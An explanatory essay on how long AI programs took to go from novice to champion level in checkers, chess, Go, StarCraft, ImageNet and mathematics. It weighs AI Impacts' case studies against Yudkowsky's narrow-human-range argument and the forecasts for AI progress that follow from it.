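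A team that started in 1967 probably could not have done the same in five years. While work on checkers programs stalled, computers became much faster, and chess programmers, including Schaeffer, improved the search methods that Chinook used. Faster computers mattered a great deal for the databases. The team took about six years, from 1989 to July 1995, to compute all positions with up to eight pieces, but repeated the computation in a month in 2001.

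## What does the checkers result show about the speed of AI progress?

Checkers programs took decades to get from novice to champion level, a range that AI should cross almost at once according to the human range argument. From this and similar cases, AI Impacts infers that the human range is wide when measured by the development effort needed to cross it, even if the brains of a novice and a champion are very similar.

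The number of years alone is not a fair test, because progress in a field may be slow at every stage. A better test is the share of the time that programs spent inside the human range. From the first attempt in 1951 to Chinook's title in 1994 is 43 years, and AI Impacts puts 33 to 38 of them inside the range:

33 / 43 ≈ 77%

38 / 43 ≈ 88%

If the range were very narrow, this share should have been small. The figures fall only to 67% and 78% if we count from 1945, around when engineers finished the first general-purpose electronic computers.

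### Chess, Go, StarCraft and ImageNet

AI Impacts published four similar case studies in the same month as the checkers page. They define the bottom and top of the range differently, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| Task | Crossing time | Bottom of the range | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 years (1957–2006) | A program rated about 800 | A program rated above the best human |
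| Checkers | 38 years (1956–1994) | Samuel's televised program | Chinook's six draws with Tinsley |
| Go | Over 30 years (before 1987–2017) | Programs better than beginners | A win over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | About 20 years (1998–2018) | Bots that could beat a recent learner | A win over a player ranked about 13th |
| ImageNet | 3 years (2012–2015) | The median of five untrained people | The better of two trained people |

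The start date for chess comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which relies on an unsourced diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2,851. AI Impacts did not count Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, because winning one match does not prove that a program is the stronger player. It was less strict for checkers, where it accepted six draws. By that standard, AI would have finished crossing the human range in chess in 1997, after 40 years, which is nearly the same time as in checkers.

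Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used informed guesses about early programs, partly from David Fotland, who wrote a successful one. These guesses suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987, but don't show when they first passed that level. The first Go program dates from 1968, so AI took between 30 and 49 years to cross the human range.

The end date for Go is firmer. The program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and in October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Rating systems assume that the odds of winning multiply from one pairing to the next. If the May version could win just 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new version would therefore have had even odds:

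(11/89) × (89/11) = 1

AlphaGo had just won a match against Ke Jie, so it was almost certainly above 11%.

StarCraft is the weakest of the five cases. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. AlphaStar beat the professional player MaNa 5–0 in December 2018. The page's table lists this as superhuman, but the text describes it only as "high professional level", so AI may not have fully crossed the human range. The start date is also for the original 1998 game, while AlphaStar played its sequel. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), Korzekwa wrote that critics were mostly right to attribute AlphaStar's win to faster and more accurate control than any human has.

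ImageNet is a large collection of labelled images. A program makes five guesses about what an image shows, and is right if one of them matches the label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people, including its own researchers, to set the bottom of the human range. The five scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet, a neural network, passed that median in 2012 with about 85%. The top of the range was a trained person who scored 94.9%, which a program beat in 2015 with 95.5%.

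Nobody labels ImageNet pictures competitively, so AI Impacts did not know how well a talented, well-trained person would do. If the top of the human range were higher, the crossing would have taken longer. Even so, ImageNet fits the human range argument much better than checkers does. Work on image classification goes back at least to 1998, so the crossing took at most 18% of the time spent on the problem (3 of 17 years).

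### Attention, board games and training

The 38 years reflect how much attention checkers received as well as how difficult it was, and researchers neglected it for about 22 of them. That still leaves about 16 years of serious work, three times as long as programs took to reach beginner level. Chess is better evidence that neglect doesn't fully explain the slow progress, because it attracted far more research than checkers and still took 40 to 49 years.

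But a year of work in the 2020s involves much more development than a year of Samuel's spare time. *The road from human level to superintelligent AI* points out that investment, hardware quality and software efficiency are all growing exponentially. The same amount of development effort now fits into fewer years. The checkers result is therefore better evidence that the human range is wide than that future crossings will take decades.

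AI Impacts acknowledges that most of the cases are board games. Grace says backgammon programs took about two decades, but conceded in 2015 that board games might be so similar to each other that they are all exceptions.

Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* provides some evidence from outside games. It covers programs that diagnose the eye disease from images. In 1996 a program detected 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while the average eye doctor managed 82% and 95%. A Google program reached 98% and 93% in 2016. Johnson gives about ten years as the time from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates on the page are twenty years apart. Either is a long time to cross such a small part of the human range.

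A broader study also found gradual progress. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that Neil Thompson, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT examined thousands of tasks from across the US economy and found that AI's ability at them rose rapidly but steadily, without sudden surges. This is evidence against AI crossing the human range in one day, but not against it doing so in a few years.

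The objection that checkers measures training rather than intelligence is harder to answer. A reader of Grace's 2015 post compared a human chess player to a language model that first learns general skills and then trains on British history. The second stage may greatly improve its answers about British history without making it more intelligent. Likewise, a champion may be no more intelligent than a novice, only much better practised. Einstein could have been a checkers novice, so the distance that programs crossed in checkers is not the distance from the village idiot to Einstein on Yudkowsky's chart.

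ImageNet fits this explanation. Checkers champions practise for decades, but the trained people in the ImageNet comparison had practised on only a few hundred images. That practice could not have put them very far ahead of the untrained people, and programs went from the untrained level to the trained level in three years.

The objection matters less for forecasts about work. A good lawyer or scientist also has years of training, and an AI that replaces one has to match the trained person, so the relevant distance is the one from novice to champion.

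### Hardware, algorithms and self-improvement

Grace raised another doubt in 2015. Progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from faster computers, while progress in general AI may come from better algorithms or more training data. The algorithms behind human thinking might also benefit much more from extra hardware than chess programs do.

Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware. Grace made a very rough estimate of what a doubling in size would do for a human brain. The standard deviation of brain size, a measure of how much it typically varies, is about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, which suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. One standard deviation in chess skill is about 300 points. If intelligence accounts for half of the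 differences in skill, the gain is

2 × 300 × ½ = 300 points

The human range in chess is about 2,000 points wide. At 30 to 60 points per doubling, crossing it through better hardware alone would take 33 to 67 doublings. At 300 points per doubling, it would take about seven doublings, or 13 years if hardware doubled every two years. Grace called the correlations behind this estimate problematic. Still, it shows how the human range could be wide for one kind of program and much narrower for another.

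AI could also speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual version, in which early systems speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and systems near human level do most of the research. The last stages then take much less time than the first. Samuel's program adjusted its own weights, but neither it nor Chinook could design a better learning method or a faster computer. AI Impacts accepts that past crossing times are less informative about AI that improves itself, but argues that the size of the human range relative to the distance below it should still be informative.

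That reply is only partly right. If most of the progress programs have to make lies within the human range, they still have far to go when they reach the bottom of it. But they may be able to do useful research well before they reach the top, which would speed up the rest of their progress.

### Why the human range looks wide

Grace used an analogy to explain why nearly identical brains can perform very differently. In a yard full of rocket cars, some go hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl because of a broken fuel tank. Fixing a broken one might take an afternoon, because nearly all of the design work is already done. But someone who has built a car from scratch that crawls at the same speed may be two centuries of engineering away from a fast one.

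Human brains may vary for a similar reason. Each generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people always carry more of them than others. This would produce differences in intelligence whether a better brain was easy or hard to design, so AI Impacts says that human variation reveals little about how hard it is to improve a mind. This undermines the argument that AI progress will be fast because human brains are similar, but it does not show that progress will be slow. Evidence for that has to come from the history of the programs themselves.

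Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing and tried to reconcile them. He thought mutations left too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Alexander also suggested that the brain is poorly suited to games like chess. Alexander imagined a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. A bad chess player may be using a powerful brain in a similarly roundabout way, while a master has learned to use more of its power directly. This would explain why the human range is wide in checkers but narrow in recognising images, which brains evolved to do. Alexander doubted this explanation because of self-driving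 cars. Driving also depends on abilities that brains evolved for, yet in 2017 the cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander also considered that a program could be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, putting its average inside the human range. This surely happens, but Alexander found it surprising that the average would land there so often.

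Alexander's favorite explanation was that the human range is enormous because humans are so far beyond other animals. He illustrated this with an invented scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is three quarters of the distance from zero to Einstein, about the same share as AI Impacts' lower figure for checkers. The match is a coincidence, since Alexander made up the numbers, but the checkers result would be normal on a scale like this.

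As weak support, Alexander compared brain sizes. The brains in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. The spread among the men was 450, not much less than the gap of 550 between the smallest man's brain and the largest chimpanzee's.

If this explanation is right, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross the human range in skills like scientific planning. But the explanation would also mean that evolution raised intelligence enormously in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen.

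### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the last few years had shown the village idiot and Einstein chart to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism, but added that it was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

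Readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. Some thought the chart had always been about how much room there is above Einstein, not about development time. Others remembered a prediction that AI would go from nearly useless to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky replied that the concession was about how long AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. The chart has no time axis, but in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had expected a sudden rise in AI's abilities to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

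Some readers defended the chart by blaming the way companies build language models. These models learn from human writing, and the internet has much more writing by ordinary people than by geniuses. A model could therefore reach ordinary ability quickly and then slow down for lack of good examples, while a different kind of AI might not. This explanation is possible, but it makes the chart harder to test, because any slow crossing can be blamed on the method.

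Yudkowsky's 7% is far below the 77% to 88% for checkers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because AI in general had not clearly reached Einstein's level by 2025, so the crossing was probably unfinished. A small share of the time can also contain a large share of the effort. Suppose the effort going into AI had doubled every two years for 75 years. The share of all that effort that fell in the last five years would be

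1 − 2^(−5/2) ≈ 82%

The two-year doubling is only an illustration, but it shows that AI could cross a very wide human range in five years if enough people and computers were working on it by then.

### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

Mathematics provides a recent test outside games. In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released 8,500 grade-school problems with their paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Even the largest language models often got these problems wrong. The researchers improved the results by having a model write many solutions to each problem and training a second model to pick the best one. OpenAI, where they worked, reported that the system scored 55% on a set of these problems, while a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. Models did much worse on a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. GPT-3 and other models solved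 between 2.9% and 6.9% of them, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers find that large language models struggle with math*.

By July 2025 a model could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini Deep Think had scored 35 out of 42, as marked by the contest's coordinators. A year earlier the company had scored 28, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. OpenAI's model also scored 35. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, according to Willison (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. These results were still below the top of the human range. Gold typically goes to the best 8% of contestants, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google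 AI Cracks Gold at Maths Olympiad with Gemini Deep Think*, and the contestants are not professional mathematicians.

In 2026 AI began to solve problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. The Decoder reported in May that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. 2026 is a reasonable date for AI reaching the top of the human range in mathematics, although solving famous problems does not show that AI beats the best mathematicians at everything they do.

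The crossing time depends heavily on the start date:

| Start | What AI could do | Years to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved some algebra word problems | 62 |
| 2021 | OpenAI's system nearly matched children on grade-school problems | 5 |
| 2024 | Language models reached the village idiot's level, on Yudkowsky's later dating | 2 |

The 1964 date comes from *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, which traces research on word problems back to STUDENT. It marks a first attempt better than it marks beginner level, because STUDENT could handle only problems in a restricted form of English. Choosing a starting date is harder here than in checkers, where a program has to play the whole game. In mathematics, computers were better than everyone at arithmetic decades before they could match children on word problems. The 2024 date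 is too late, since language models were already close to the children's level in 2021.

If the crossing began in 2021, AI took about five years to cross the human range in mathematics, compared with 38 in checkers. Research on word problems had gone on for 57 years before that, so the crossing took 5 of 62 years, or 8%. That is close to Yudkowsky's 7% and about a tenth of the share in checkers. It is still much slower than the overnight crossing in Alexander's example. About four years passed between a system that nearly matched schoolchildren and one that won Olympiad gold, and most of another year passed before AI solved problems that professionals had failed to solve.
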